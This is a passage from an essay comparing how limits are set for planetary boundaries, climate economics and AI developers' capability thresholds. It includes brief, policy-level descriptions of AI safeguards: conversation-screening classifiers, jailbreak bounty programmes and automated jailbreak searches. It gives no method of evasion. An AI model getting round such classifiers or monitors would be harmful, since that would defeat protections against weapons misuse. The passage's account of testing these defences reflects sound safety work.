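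For biodiversity, the planetary boundaries paper started from the fossil record, in which between 0.1 and 1 species per million died out each year. It set the limit at 10, ten times the upper figure, and the top of the uncertainty range at 100. The actual rate was already at least 100. The paper acknowledged that scientists could not yet measure how much biodiversity the planet needs, and that some species, such as corals and top predators, matter far more than a simple count can show. Legal Planet, a blog run by environmental lawyers, called the limit "a complete shot in the dark" and complained that the paper then presented it as a firm limit on human activity. That criticism is fair as a description of the number 10, but it matters less for the conclusion, since any limit up to 100 would have led to much the same conclusion about present extinctions.

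For phosphorus, however, the planetary boundaries paper set the limit above an estimated danger point. Modelling suggested that a lasting increase of 20 per cent over the natural flow might have been enough to starve ancient oceans of oxygen and cause mass extinctions. The paper put the boundary at ten times the natural flow, a little above the eight or nine times that people had already reached. It chose this higher limit because phosphorus builds up very slowly in the deep ocean. Doubling it would take around 10,000 years, and in the paper's model a tenfold flow lasting 1,000 years raised the oxygen-starved share of the ocean from 14 to 22 per cent. So the limit is safe for some centuries and perhaps unsafe for longer. Oceanography can't settle whether that is good enough, because the answer depends on how much people owe to the very distant future.

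### What changed between 2009 and 2026

The number of crossed planetary boundaries has risen from three to seven since 2009. Much of the rise comes from changes in what scientists measure, so the count is a poor guide to how fast the planet has got worse.

| Assessment | Boundaries with a number | Boundaries crossed | New crossings | Source of the new crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 7 | 3 | Climate change, biodiversity loss, nitrogen | First assessment |
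| 2015 | 8 | 4 | Land use | New control variable |
| 2023 | 9 | 6 | Fresh water, novel entities | New control variable; first assessment |
| 2025 | 9 | 7 | Ocean acidification | New readings of the original variable |
| 2026 | 9 | 7 | None | |

Land use is the clearest example of how changing the control variable can change whether a boundary counts as crossed. In 2009 the variable was the share of ice-free land under crops. The limit was 15 per cent and the actual figure about 12, which left room for roughly 400 million more hectares of farmland. The 2015 revision measured the remaining forest instead, because forests do more than fields to regulate the climate. By that measure people had already crossed the boundary, even though farmers had not used up the 3 percentage points left in 2009.

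The same happened with fresh water. In 2009 people consumed about 2,600 cubic kilometres a year from rivers, lakes and aquifers, well below the limit of 4,000. Scientists later added a limit for "green water", the soil moisture that plants draw on. It allows soils to be unusually wet or dry for their location on no more than 10 per cent of ice-free land, and the actual share is 18 per cent. *Global food trade alleviates transgressions of planetary boundaries at the national scale* dates this crossing to 2022. It gives the same year for novel entities, which are plastics and other substances that are new to the planet. There was no earlier measurement of novel entities for comparison.

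Other revisions changed a limit without changing the finding that it had been crossed. For nitrogen, a study based on water quality replaced the first guess and raised the limit from 35 to 62 million tonnes, which shows that better evidence can loosen a limit. Biermann (2012) gives human use as about 121 million tonnes, three and a half times the old limit and twice the new one. *Earth Beyond Six of Nine Planetary Boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a new variable for ecosystem health, the share of the planet's plant growth that people take. *How Circular Can the Chemical Industry Sector Be(come)?* puts that share at 30 per cent, against an upper limit of 20. According to the press release *Gaia (2023)*, the 2023 revision was the first to give a measure for all nine boundaries.

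Ocean acidification is the only boundary crossed since 2009 on a variable chosen at the outset. The limit is 80 per cent of the pre-industrial aragonite level. The level was 84 per cent in 2009 and fell below the limit as the sea absorbed more carbon dioxide, although scientists recognised the crossing only later.

This doesn't mean the scientists inflated the count. They had a reason for each new variable, and the older readings got worse too. According to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026), all seven crossed boundaries are further past their limits than ever. Only ozone and aerosols, the fine particles in the air, have improved over the past decade, and the global figure for aerosols can hide dangerous levels in some regions. But the number of variables keeps growing. The 2025 edition of the Potsdam institute's yearly assessment, PIK's *Planetary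 Health Check 2025* (2025), used 13, and Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), a companion website to the next edition, lists 14. One bad reading can be enough to put a boundary in the crossed column, as it was for fresh water, so each added variable makes a crossing more likely.

AI developers replace their tests much more often than Earth scientists replace control variables, so they will run into this problem sooner. A company that swaps one test for another can report a crossing, or avoid reporting one, without any change in its model. Running both tests for a while would let outsiders see whether a different result came from the model or the test.

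Rockström and colleagues set each boundary on the assumption that people respect all the others. They expected that crossing one would shift the rest. For instance, forests that have lost many species may cope less well with heat, which would lower the safe level of carbon dioxide. People have now crossed seven of the nine boundaries, so the assumption no longer holds. By their reasoning, some of the published limits are probably too loose, though nobody can yet say by how much.

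### When harm to people makes the limit stricter

The planet can stay stable while many people suffer. *Diagnosing earth's tipping points* gives air pollution and humid heat as examples, since both can harm people at levels that don't destabilize the planet. Rockström, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, therefore set two limits for each process. The "safe" limit protects the stability of the Earth system, and the "just" limit protects people from significant harm, such as widespread loss of lives, homes or livelihoods. The stricter of the two becomes the final boundary.

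Considering justice changed the limits most for climate and air pollution. The paper put the safe limit for warming at 1.5°C, but estimated that 1°C already exposed tens of millions of people to extreme humid heat. At 1.5°C, more than 200 million could face average temperatures that people have rarely lived with, and more than 500 million could face long-term sea level rise. It set the just limit at 1°C, which the world had already passed.

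For aerosols, the danger point in the Earth system is a shift in the monsoon. The existing limit was an optical depth of 0.25 to 0.50, a measure of how much sunlight the particles block. To protect people's lungs, "Safe and just Earth system boundaries" adopts a health standard of 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, which corresponds to an optical depth of about 0.17. About 85 per cent of the world's people breathe air that is worse than this. The limit on surplus nitrogen changed much less, because polluted water harms lakes before it harms people. Counting nitrate in drinking water lowered the global limit from 61 to 57 million tonnes a year. The world exceeded seven of the eight limits that the paper quantifies globally.

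Setting the safe limit requires an estimate of where something breaks. The just limit doesn't depend on a danger point, because the number of people harmed rises steadily with the temperature and somebody has to decide how many are too many. The cut-off chosen was "tens of millions", in line with the scale at which the UN's climate panel describes risk as severe. A cut-off of one million would have given a lower limit. The just limit is therefore closer to a risk threshold, which limits harm itself, than to the original planetary boundaries.

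The safe limit for warming also involved more choice than it seems to. "Safe and just Earth system boundaries" rates the likelihood of setting off a tipping point as low up to 1°C, moderate above that, high above 1.5°C and very high above 2°C. Taking the cautious end, as in 2009, would have meant a limit of 1°C, and the paper notes that the old boundary of 350 ppm corresponds to about that much warming. It sets the limit at 1.5°C, where moderate turns into high, on the ground that this avoids the most severe impacts, and points out that the figure matches the Paris Agreement. The evidence about ice sheets had not become more reassuring since 2009, but the paper accepts more risk as safe. Its just limit then brings the overall limit back to 1°C.

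Stricter limits can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Rockström, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that poor farmers often need more fertiliser, and that respecting the water limits would sharply restrict current water use. They treat their boundaries as necessary but not sufficient for justice, and also call for guaranteed access to food, water and energy. They concede that the world may not return to 1°C of warming in the foreseeable future, so those who suffer will need compensation and help adapting.

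### Who may choose the numbers

Rockström and colleagues wrote that deciding how far to stay from the danger takes "normative judgments" about how a society should handle risk, and that a boundary's position depends on how much risk the global community is willing to take. But they judged for themselves where the low end of each range lay and put the limit there, without asking the global community.

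Critics have focused on that gap. Robinson and Maggs, in *Bounding the Planetary Future*, take up the complaint that researchers' value judgments end up looking like scientific facts, which makes other people less willing to listen. They would replace inviolable boundaries with a debate about values. In their 2020 review of the framework's first decade, Frank Biermann and Rakhyun Kim treated where to place a boundary as a political question, because societies differ in the risks they will accept. That question is more pressing because every institution listed in the 2009 paper was in Europe, the United States or Australia, while many of the people who would have to forgo cropland or fertiliser live elsewhere.

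How scientists present the boundaries to the public has helped the critics. The website of PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) calls them "scientifically defined guardrails". The science does define the range, at least for carbon dioxide, though for nitrogen there was hardly a range. But science alone cannot settle whether the limit belongs at the bottom of the range. A reader of the website would not learn that the 350 ppm limit is partly a decision about risk.

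One reply is that governments had no list of planetary limits to vote on until scientists drew one up, and that the list bound nobody. The alternative was a process like the one behind the 2°C goal of that period, which Rockström and colleagues describe as a mixture of climate projections, views about which impacts are acceptable, and guesses about what was politically realistic after so much delay. That process had more democratic authority, but it also let the difficulty of cutting emissions influence how much warming to accept, so readers could no longer tell from the figure how dangerous scientists thought the warming was. Keeping the judgment about danger separate from the difficulty of cutting emissions is a good reason to let scientists publish a limit of their own, as long as they are open about the value judgment in it.

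The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Democratising planetary boundaries* looks for an answer in research on deliberative democracy, the study of how citizens can reach decisions by reasoning together. Under such an approach, scientists might estimate the range of uncertainty and the risk at each point in it, and a body with a public mandate would then choose where to set the limit. Bishop had wanted much the same for the condor, with economists reporting the cost and the public deciding whether to pay it.

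The 2023 paper partly does this. It offers its limits as a proposal for scholars and wider society to debate, and its contributors came from a wider group of countries, including China, India, Ghana and Kenya. More usefully, it gives the risk at several levels of warming. A reader who thinks a moderate chance of losing the Greenland ice sheet is too much can use its table to choose 1°C, and one who would accept a high chance can choose a higher limit. With the single figure of 350 ppm, neither reader can tell how much of their disagreement is about how the ice will respond and how much is about what risk to accept.

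It is still unclear which body could choose a limit for the whole planet, and in *Integrating the ocean into the Planetary Boundaries framework* a panel of experts was discussing whether scientists alone should do it. A company that sets its own AI capability threshold lacks a mandate, as the Earth scientists did, but it earns more if the threshold is high, whereas they stood to gain nothing from a lax limit. That makes it more important for a developer than it was for Rockström to publish the whole range of uncertainty and the risk at each level, so that people without a stake in the product can check which point it picked.

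## Weighing costs against benefits without a fixed limit

Rockström and colleagues set their limits without counting the cost of respecting them, and Bishop considered cost only as grounds for an exception. Many economists would start with the cost, weigh it against the benefits for each step, and redo the comparison when the evidence changes.

### Every limit puts a price on harm

Their main argument is that setting a limit still requires weighing costs against benefits. Because of the bridge's 25-tonne limit, a 30-tonne crane faces a £300 detour. If the crane has a one in a million chance of bringing the bridge down, a council that turns it away pays £300 to remove that chance, which makes sense only if a collapse would cost at least £300 million. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, turning the crane away makes sense if a collapse would cost at least £3 million. The sign shows the same limit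 in both cases, so taxpayers cannot tell how much risk their £300 removes.

Hidden prices can also be inconsistent. Suppose a government spends £100 million for each life it saves by holding a pollution limit, while a road-safety programme that could save a life for every £1 million has run out of money. Moving £100 million from the pollution limit to the roads would save a hundred lives and lose one, but officials who treat the limit as fixed will never make that comparison.

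That argument assumes somebody would spend the savings on protecting the public elsewhere. A finance ministry can do that, but an AI developer that relaxes a capability threshold will probably spend the money on its next model, leaving the public with no extra protection.

### Nordhaus and the 2°C limit

The best-known analysis of this kind is William Nordhaus's DICE model of the climate and the economy. In the model, both warming and cutting emissions reduce world output. A computer searches for the emissions path that gives people the most welfare over time. A temperature limit adds a constraint to that search, so within the model it can only lower welfare or leave it unchanged.

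Nordhaus considered the United Nations' temperature targets uneconomic or unattainable and recommended 3.5°C of warming in 2100, according to Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) put the optimum lower, at 2.7°C, in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*. A summary of the same title by Mirova, an asset manager, gives 2.6°C for the version published in 2024.

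The estimate of damage nearly doubled between the 2016 and 2023 models. Barrage and Nordhaus now expect 3°C of warming to cost 3.12 per cent of world output. About half of that comes from published studies of damage, 1 percentage point from a study of tipping points, and half a point from their own judgement about what the studies leave out. They also lowered the average discount rate from 4.2 to 3.9 per cent a year and allowed for cuts in methane and other gases. They had not yet worked out how much each change contributed, but they did run the 2023 model with other assumptions:

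| Assumption | Optimal warming in 2100 |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 2.73°C |
| Discount rate of 5% a year | 3.03°C |
| Discount rate of 3% a year | 2.62°C |
| Discount rate of 2% a year | 2.22°C |
| Discount rate of 1% a year | 1.85°C |
| Damage about three times as large | 1.93°C |

Harm a century from now counts for almost 50 times as much at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year as at 5 per cent. The moral philosopher Kelleher (2019), in *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize*, calls Nordhaus's discount rates among the highest in climate economics and a key reason why Nordhaus rejected the 2°C limit. Hänsel and colleagues found that the UN climate targets may be optimal even in Nordhaus's DICE model once they updated it. Wijst, Bosello and Dasgupta used different damage estimates in *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature*. They put the loss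 at 3°C of warming at 10 to 12 per cent of economic output and the optimum below 2°C. Estimates of the optimum in *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* range from about 1°C to 4.5°C, depending partly on how the world economy develops.

A government that wanted a stable rule would find this discouraging. Economists who favour weighing can reply that anyone can see which assumption changed their answer, whereas the 350 ppm boundary stayed put partly because nobody had to say what keeping to it was worth. That openness is a fair point in favour of weighing. But the carbon that a government allows while the best estimate is 3.5°C stays in the air after the estimate falls to 2.7°C, so allowing too much is much harder to correct than allowing too little.

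The 2023 model is more useful for estimating what limits would cost than for replacing them. Keeping warming to 2°C would need a carbon price of $155 a tonne in 2040, against $90 on the optimal path. It would leave the world about $24 trillion poorer than the optimal path would, or 0.4 per cent of the present value of all future consumption, but still $83 trillion richer than under current policy. A government that distrusted the damage estimates could reasonably pay the $24 trillion as insurance. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would cost almost $1 quadrillion, or around 16 per cent of the same total. Anyone applying Bishop's exception for intolerable cost needs figures like these.

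The low cost of the 2°C limit also shows how little the standard calculation depends on danger points. DICE makes damage grow with the square of the warming, so damage doesn't jump at 2°C. Barrage and Nordhaus point out that imposing a tight limit is equivalent to assuming that damage rises sharply at that limit.

### When a fixed quantity beats a price

Even an economist who weighs everything may end up recommending a fixed quantity. Martin Weitzman showed when in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Suppose a regulator wants factories to cut pollution but doesn't know exactly what the cuts will cost. It can order a fixed amount of cuts and accept whatever they cost. Or it can charge for each tonne of pollution and accept whatever cuts the factories then choose to make. In its simplest form, Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the charge is

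Δ = σ²(*c* − *b*) / 2*c*²

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of cutting one more tonne, *c* is how fast that cost rises as the cuts get deeper, and *b* is how fast the damage from one more tonne rises as pollution grows. With σ² = 16, *c* = 2 and *b* = 1, the charge does better than a fixed quantity by 2. If *b* is 6, the charge does worse by 8, and the regulator should fix the quantity, because a charge leaves the amount of pollution uncertain and a little extra pollution does a lot of extra harm.

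Damage rises about as steeply as it can at a danger point, but the formula supports a fixed limit there only if people know roughly where the point is. Suppose crossing it causes damage *D*, and it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 40 to 100 on some scale. Each additional unit in that range then adds *D*/60 to the expected damage. Because that amount stays constant, *b* is zero and a charge is the better choice. If the range runs only from 69 to 71, expected damage climbs from zero to *D* within two units, and a fixed quantity is much safer.

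The danger points for AI are closer to the wide case, so Weitzman's result supports capability thresholds less than it first seems. But a charge works only if the polluter can pay it, and no developer could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

### Stepping towards an unknown danger point

The same range shows how a weighted tradeoff works over successive steps. Suppose people have reached 40 safely and are considering a step of 5. The danger point is equally likely to be anywhere in the remaining 60 units, so the chance of crossing it is 5/60, or about 8 per cent. If they reach 80 safely, only 20 units remain, and the chance for the same step is 5/20, or 25 per cent. Each safe step rules out the levels already covered, which makes the next step of the same size more likely to cross the danger point. In general, a step of size *s* from level *x*, with the top of the range at *U*, has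 a chance of *s*/(*U* − *x*) of crossing it.

A step is worth taking if its gain exceeds that chance multiplied by the loss. Let each step gain 20. The stopping point then depends on the size of the loss:

| Loss from crossing | Level at which to stop | Chance of crossing on the way there |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 85 | 75% |
| 120 | 70 | 50% |
| 180 | 55 | 25% |
| 240 or more | 40 | 0% |

With a loss of 120, weighing costs against benefits at each step leads to approving six steps in a row, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster overall. The arithmetic is correct, and someone who faced many small, unrelated gambles of this kind would do well by following it. But a person who approves each step separately may never notice the overall risk.

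If the loss from a disaster is at least 12 times the gain from one step, even the first step isn't worth taking. Taking smaller steps doesn't help, because half a step has half the gain and half the risk. People who weigh costs against benefits then stop at 40, the same point as people who set a hard cap at the cautious end of the range. If both sides agree that the loss from a disaster would be vastly larger than the gain from one more step, their disagreement about method makes little difference to what they do.

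The two approaches disagree again if the range gets longer. Suppose new research suggests that the danger point could be as high as 200. The chance of crossing it on the first step drops from 8 to 3 per cent, and the loss would have to reach 32 times the gain before someone weighing the two would reject that step. Greater uncertainty about how far away the danger might be therefore makes that person more willing to take the step, while a limit set at the low end of the range stays at 40.

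Lemoine and Traeger (2014) put this reasoning into DICE in *Watch Your Step* and found that a possible tipping point lowers the optimal peak of warming by up to 0.5°C. In their working paper, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012), the tipping point is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 4.27°C, with an average of 2.5°C. In one version, crossing it makes the climate up to twice as sensitive to carbon dioxide. That possibility raises the optimal carbon tax for 2015 from about $10 to $13.50 a tonne and lowers peak warming from 3.3 to 2.8°C.

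A peak of 2.8°C is still above the average position of the danger point. On these figures, the optimal policy has about a 58 per cent chance of crossing it, compared with 73 per cent for a policy that ignores tipping. A risk this high can be optimal because tipping in this model is harmful but not ruinous. Damage still grows smoothly afterwards, and governments respond by cutting emissions harder. Lemoine and Traeger also tried a policymaker with an extreme dislike of poorly known probabilities, but this added only 6 per cent to the 2015 tax. When they let the danger point lie as high as 9°C, the best policy moved towards the one that would be best without a tipping point.

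They found one case in which weighing produces something like a fixed limit. If temperature responded to emissions at once, the best policy would hold it for most of a century at the highest level already known to be safe, because any more warming would bring back the risk of tipping. The real climate warms with a delay, which makes it hard to hold the temperature at that level and removes most of the reason to try. Because of the delay, people who have lived safely at a given temperature can infer little from that about the warming still to come from the carbon already in the air.

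### When the worst case takes over

These calculations use a loss of known size. In a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, Weitzman asked what happens when nobody knows how large the loss might be. Suppose a disaster with a loss of 100 has a 1 in 100 chance, and each doubling of the loss halves the chance. The first disaster adds 1 to the expected loss, the disaster with a loss of 200 adds another 1, and so on without end. The expected loss is infinite, even though very large disasters are very unlikely. If each doubling instead cut the chance to a quarter, the expected loss would never exceed 2.

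A distribution has a *fat tail* when the probability of outcomes falls only slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman argued that climate risk has one, because scientists have few observations of extreme warming and must estimate even the spread of possible outcomes from little evidence. He combined this with the standard assumption that the value people place on having a little more rises almost without limit as they approach having nothing. Together, these imply that society should give up nearly everything today for slightly more security later. Weitzman didn't take that literally. He limited how much harm the calculation could assign to a catastrophe, and found that the answer depended heavily on the limit he chose.

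Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the result holds only if the tail is very fat, people are very averse to risk, and society cannot learn and change course in time. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, showed in the same year that the infinity disappears if the value of a little more consumption stays finite, and that a thin tail can justify equally strict policy. Weitzman's reasoning would also apply to asteroids and engineered viruses, but nobody can spend nearly everything on each danger. The critics were right about the infinity, but they did not refute Weitzman's more practical point that the answer may depend mostly on how much weight people give to an outcome for which there are no data.

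Some people respond by setting probabilities aside and avoiding the worst outcome, as in Bishop's game. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) accepts this approach when it means giving up little. In an example he takes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, so avoiding the bullet costs only $50.

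He objects when avoiding the worst case costs a lot. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, with unknown probabilities. The rule would ban it to avoid a loss that a country would hardly notice. Or suppose a society faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 other serious hazards, some of them 90 per cent likely. If it spends everything it can afford on the first catastrophe, it has nothing left for the hazards that are almost certain to happen. He adds that regulators rarely know so little. They can often place a risk between 1 and 5 per cent, and sometimes any figure in that range leads to the same decision.

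Sunstein doesn't reject the rule altogether. He thinks it works best when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule doesn't mean giving up too much. AI meets the first condition but probably fails the second, because he expects that eliminating its worst cases would also forfeit extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Yet he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent, and he gives AI as one example. His argument therefore counts against a blanket rule much more than against precautions for AI. How strong those precautions should be depends on the size of the gains and losses.

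### How much AI risk is worth accepting

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow at a rate *g* each year but has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. He takes a year of life to be worth about $250,000 for an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as δ*v* is less than *g*, so people should stop when *v* reaches *g*/δ.

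With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, *g*/δ is 10, which is above 6, so people should run the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. With a risk of 2 per cent, *g*/δ is 5, which is below 6, so they should never start. The decision to start therefore depends on which risk figure is used, and Jones says he made up both to illustrate the tradeoff.

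How long to run the AI in the first case depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and *v* rises so slowly that people should continue for 40 years. They would end up 55 times richer, after accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, satisfaction levels off, and they should stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, after accepting a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

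In a second model, humanity takes a single gamble when it adopts the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

For γ of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little extra risk, because people can enjoy only so much of it. Longer lives justify far more risk, because years gained and years lost are measured in the same unit. Giving more weight to the future can make people more or less careful, depending on whether AI also lowers the death rate. In a version with unlimited consumption and very little discounting, the acceptable risk for γ of 2 falls to 3.1 per cent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but rises above 90 per cent if AI halves it.

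These cutoffs are too high to guide a developer, because they compare AI now with no AI ever. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. If most of the benefit would still be available in ten years, people should compare the risk with the benefit lost by waiting ten years, which is much smaller than the benefit lost by never having AI. He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, though he notes that many would think extinction worse.

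*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) gives a regulator three options for an AI system: block it, allow it, or run limited trials while gathering evidence. The choice depends on the ratio of the expected loss from wrongly blocking the system to the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. The regulator should block the system if this ratio is low enough, allow it if the ratio is high enough, and run trials if it falls in between. Trials are an option only if tests can tell dangerous systems from safe ones. If the tests are useless, the regulator avoids whichever mistake has the larger expected loss.

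Jones's later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), examines how much it would be worth paying to make AI safer. It starts from the $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that rate, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. His main case assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction over the next ten years, that money could remove up to half of this risk, and that spending one year's output would eliminate half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, even without counting future generations. By comparison, he puts the economic cost of American precautions against Covid-19 at about 4 per cent of output, for a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of the people it threatened.

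Jones then drew the uncertain figures at random 10 million times, with the extinction risk anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. It is also zero if the risk is 0.1 per cent and everything else matches his main case.

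## How AI developers and governments set capability thresholds

Jones drew the chance of extinction at random because nobody knows what it is. AI developers don't know how likely most of the dangers they worry about are either, so they have written rules that don't start from a probability. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer names a threat, describes the ability a model would need to make that threat possible, tests for that ability, and applies stated safeguards if the model has it.

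OpenAI published a framework within months of Anthropic's first one, and in May 2024 Google DeepMind became the third company to publish one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies in total that have followed Anthropic.

### One biological threshold from threat to safeguard

The threat in this example is that someone with an ordinary science degree uses a model to make and release a biological weapon. Far more people have such degrees than know how to make such a weapon, so a model that supplied the missing knowledge could greatly increase the number of possible attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives no number for "significantly".

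Developers have to turn that description into something they can measure. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests, people with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and people who also had the model scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that it had.

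The main safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Vetted users, such as vaccine researchers, can get exemptions. Anthropic also protects the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers.

The safeguards need testing too. Anthropic runs bounty programmes that pay outsiders to look for "jailbreaks", ways of getting past the classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company also built an automated system to search for jailbreaks, aiming to match or beat the combined results of all the bounty hunters. It compared the system's results with those of bounty programmes that ran from April to September 2026, and in October it declared the goal met.

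Anthropic recommends that every developer at this threshold make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Safeguards are due at the threshold even if nobody knows how likely an attack is, but someone has to judge that likelihood to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

### The thresholds of three developers

The table paraphrases the latest frameworks of the three leading developers. Anthropic's is version 3.4, from July 2026, which the company still listed as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April, and was the newest on the company's list in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising it.

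| Area | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic training make and use known types of weapon. Higher level: replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need for a new type | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" (also covers nuclear and radiological weapons) | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a weapon without human help |
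| Cyber-attacks | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Higher level: can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | High: helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research, or keeps progress at five times its 2024 speed for months |

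The companies agree most about biology, where all three worry about people who could not make a weapon without help. They agree least about cyber-attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the comparison that also proposes common limits, traces Anthropic's empty cell for cyber-attacks to an earlier version of the company's policy, which said that the right threshold was not yet clear. Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026 without settling the question, though it still tests its models for cyber-attack ability. OpenAI has two cyber levels and decided in September 2026 that its Astra model met the higher one, as it explains in *Path to Astra*.

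Developers' thresholds for AI research use similar words for different amounts of progress. Anthropic counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two years used to. If better methods and more computing power normally improve training ninefold in a year, doubled progress means an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would be 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. Google's "substantially" could mean almost anything above the usual rate. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic decided in November 2026, based on the progress it expects, that it had met its own threshold.

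Developers also attach different duties to their thresholds. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the framework did not specify what the safeguards during development would be. Google recommends a level of protection against model theft for each threshold. It weighed the tradeoffs in advance and asks for less protection in cyber than for automated research, reasoning that defenders can adapt to a stolen hacking model and that tighter security would slow innovation. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to take alone.

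### Why developers use capability in place of risk

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* connects capability thresholds with risk thresholds through a formula for the expected harm from one kind of attack:

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1 per cent succeed, and each success costs £1 million. The expected harm is £10 million. If a new model raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the harm rises to £30 million, so the model adds £20 million. If the developer releases the model only to vetted customers and it is used in a tenth of the attempts, it adds £2 million. Under a risk threshold of £5 million in added harm, the developer could make the restricted release but not the open one. A capability threshold would apply equally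 to both releases, because the model's abilities are the same.

Developers nevertheless prefer capability thresholds because *P* is the only one of these quantities they can learn much about from laboratory tests before release, though the tests give only a rough estimate. The number of attempts depends on criminals, and developers can count attacks only after release. The harm depends on how well hospitals, banks and governments defend themselves.

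Google's biology and cyber thresholds have this problem too, though they are worded in terms of harm. Google's evaluators still test what the model can do, so someone has to work out which abilities would add harm "at severe scale", and what counts as severe. A model could reach OpenAI's High level for cyber but stay below Google's cyber threshold.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, checked whether companies say how much risk they would accept. They graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, mostly because companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.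 No company published the probability or severity of the dangers it had modelled.

Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best available practice on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so missing science does not explain the whole gap. The researchers graded only what companies had written, so a careful company with a short document would score badly, and Anthropic has since replaced the version that was graded. But a low score for risk tolerance is informative even about a careful company, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a tolerance they cannot see. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, which parallels the economists' complaint about hidden prices.

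### What governments require

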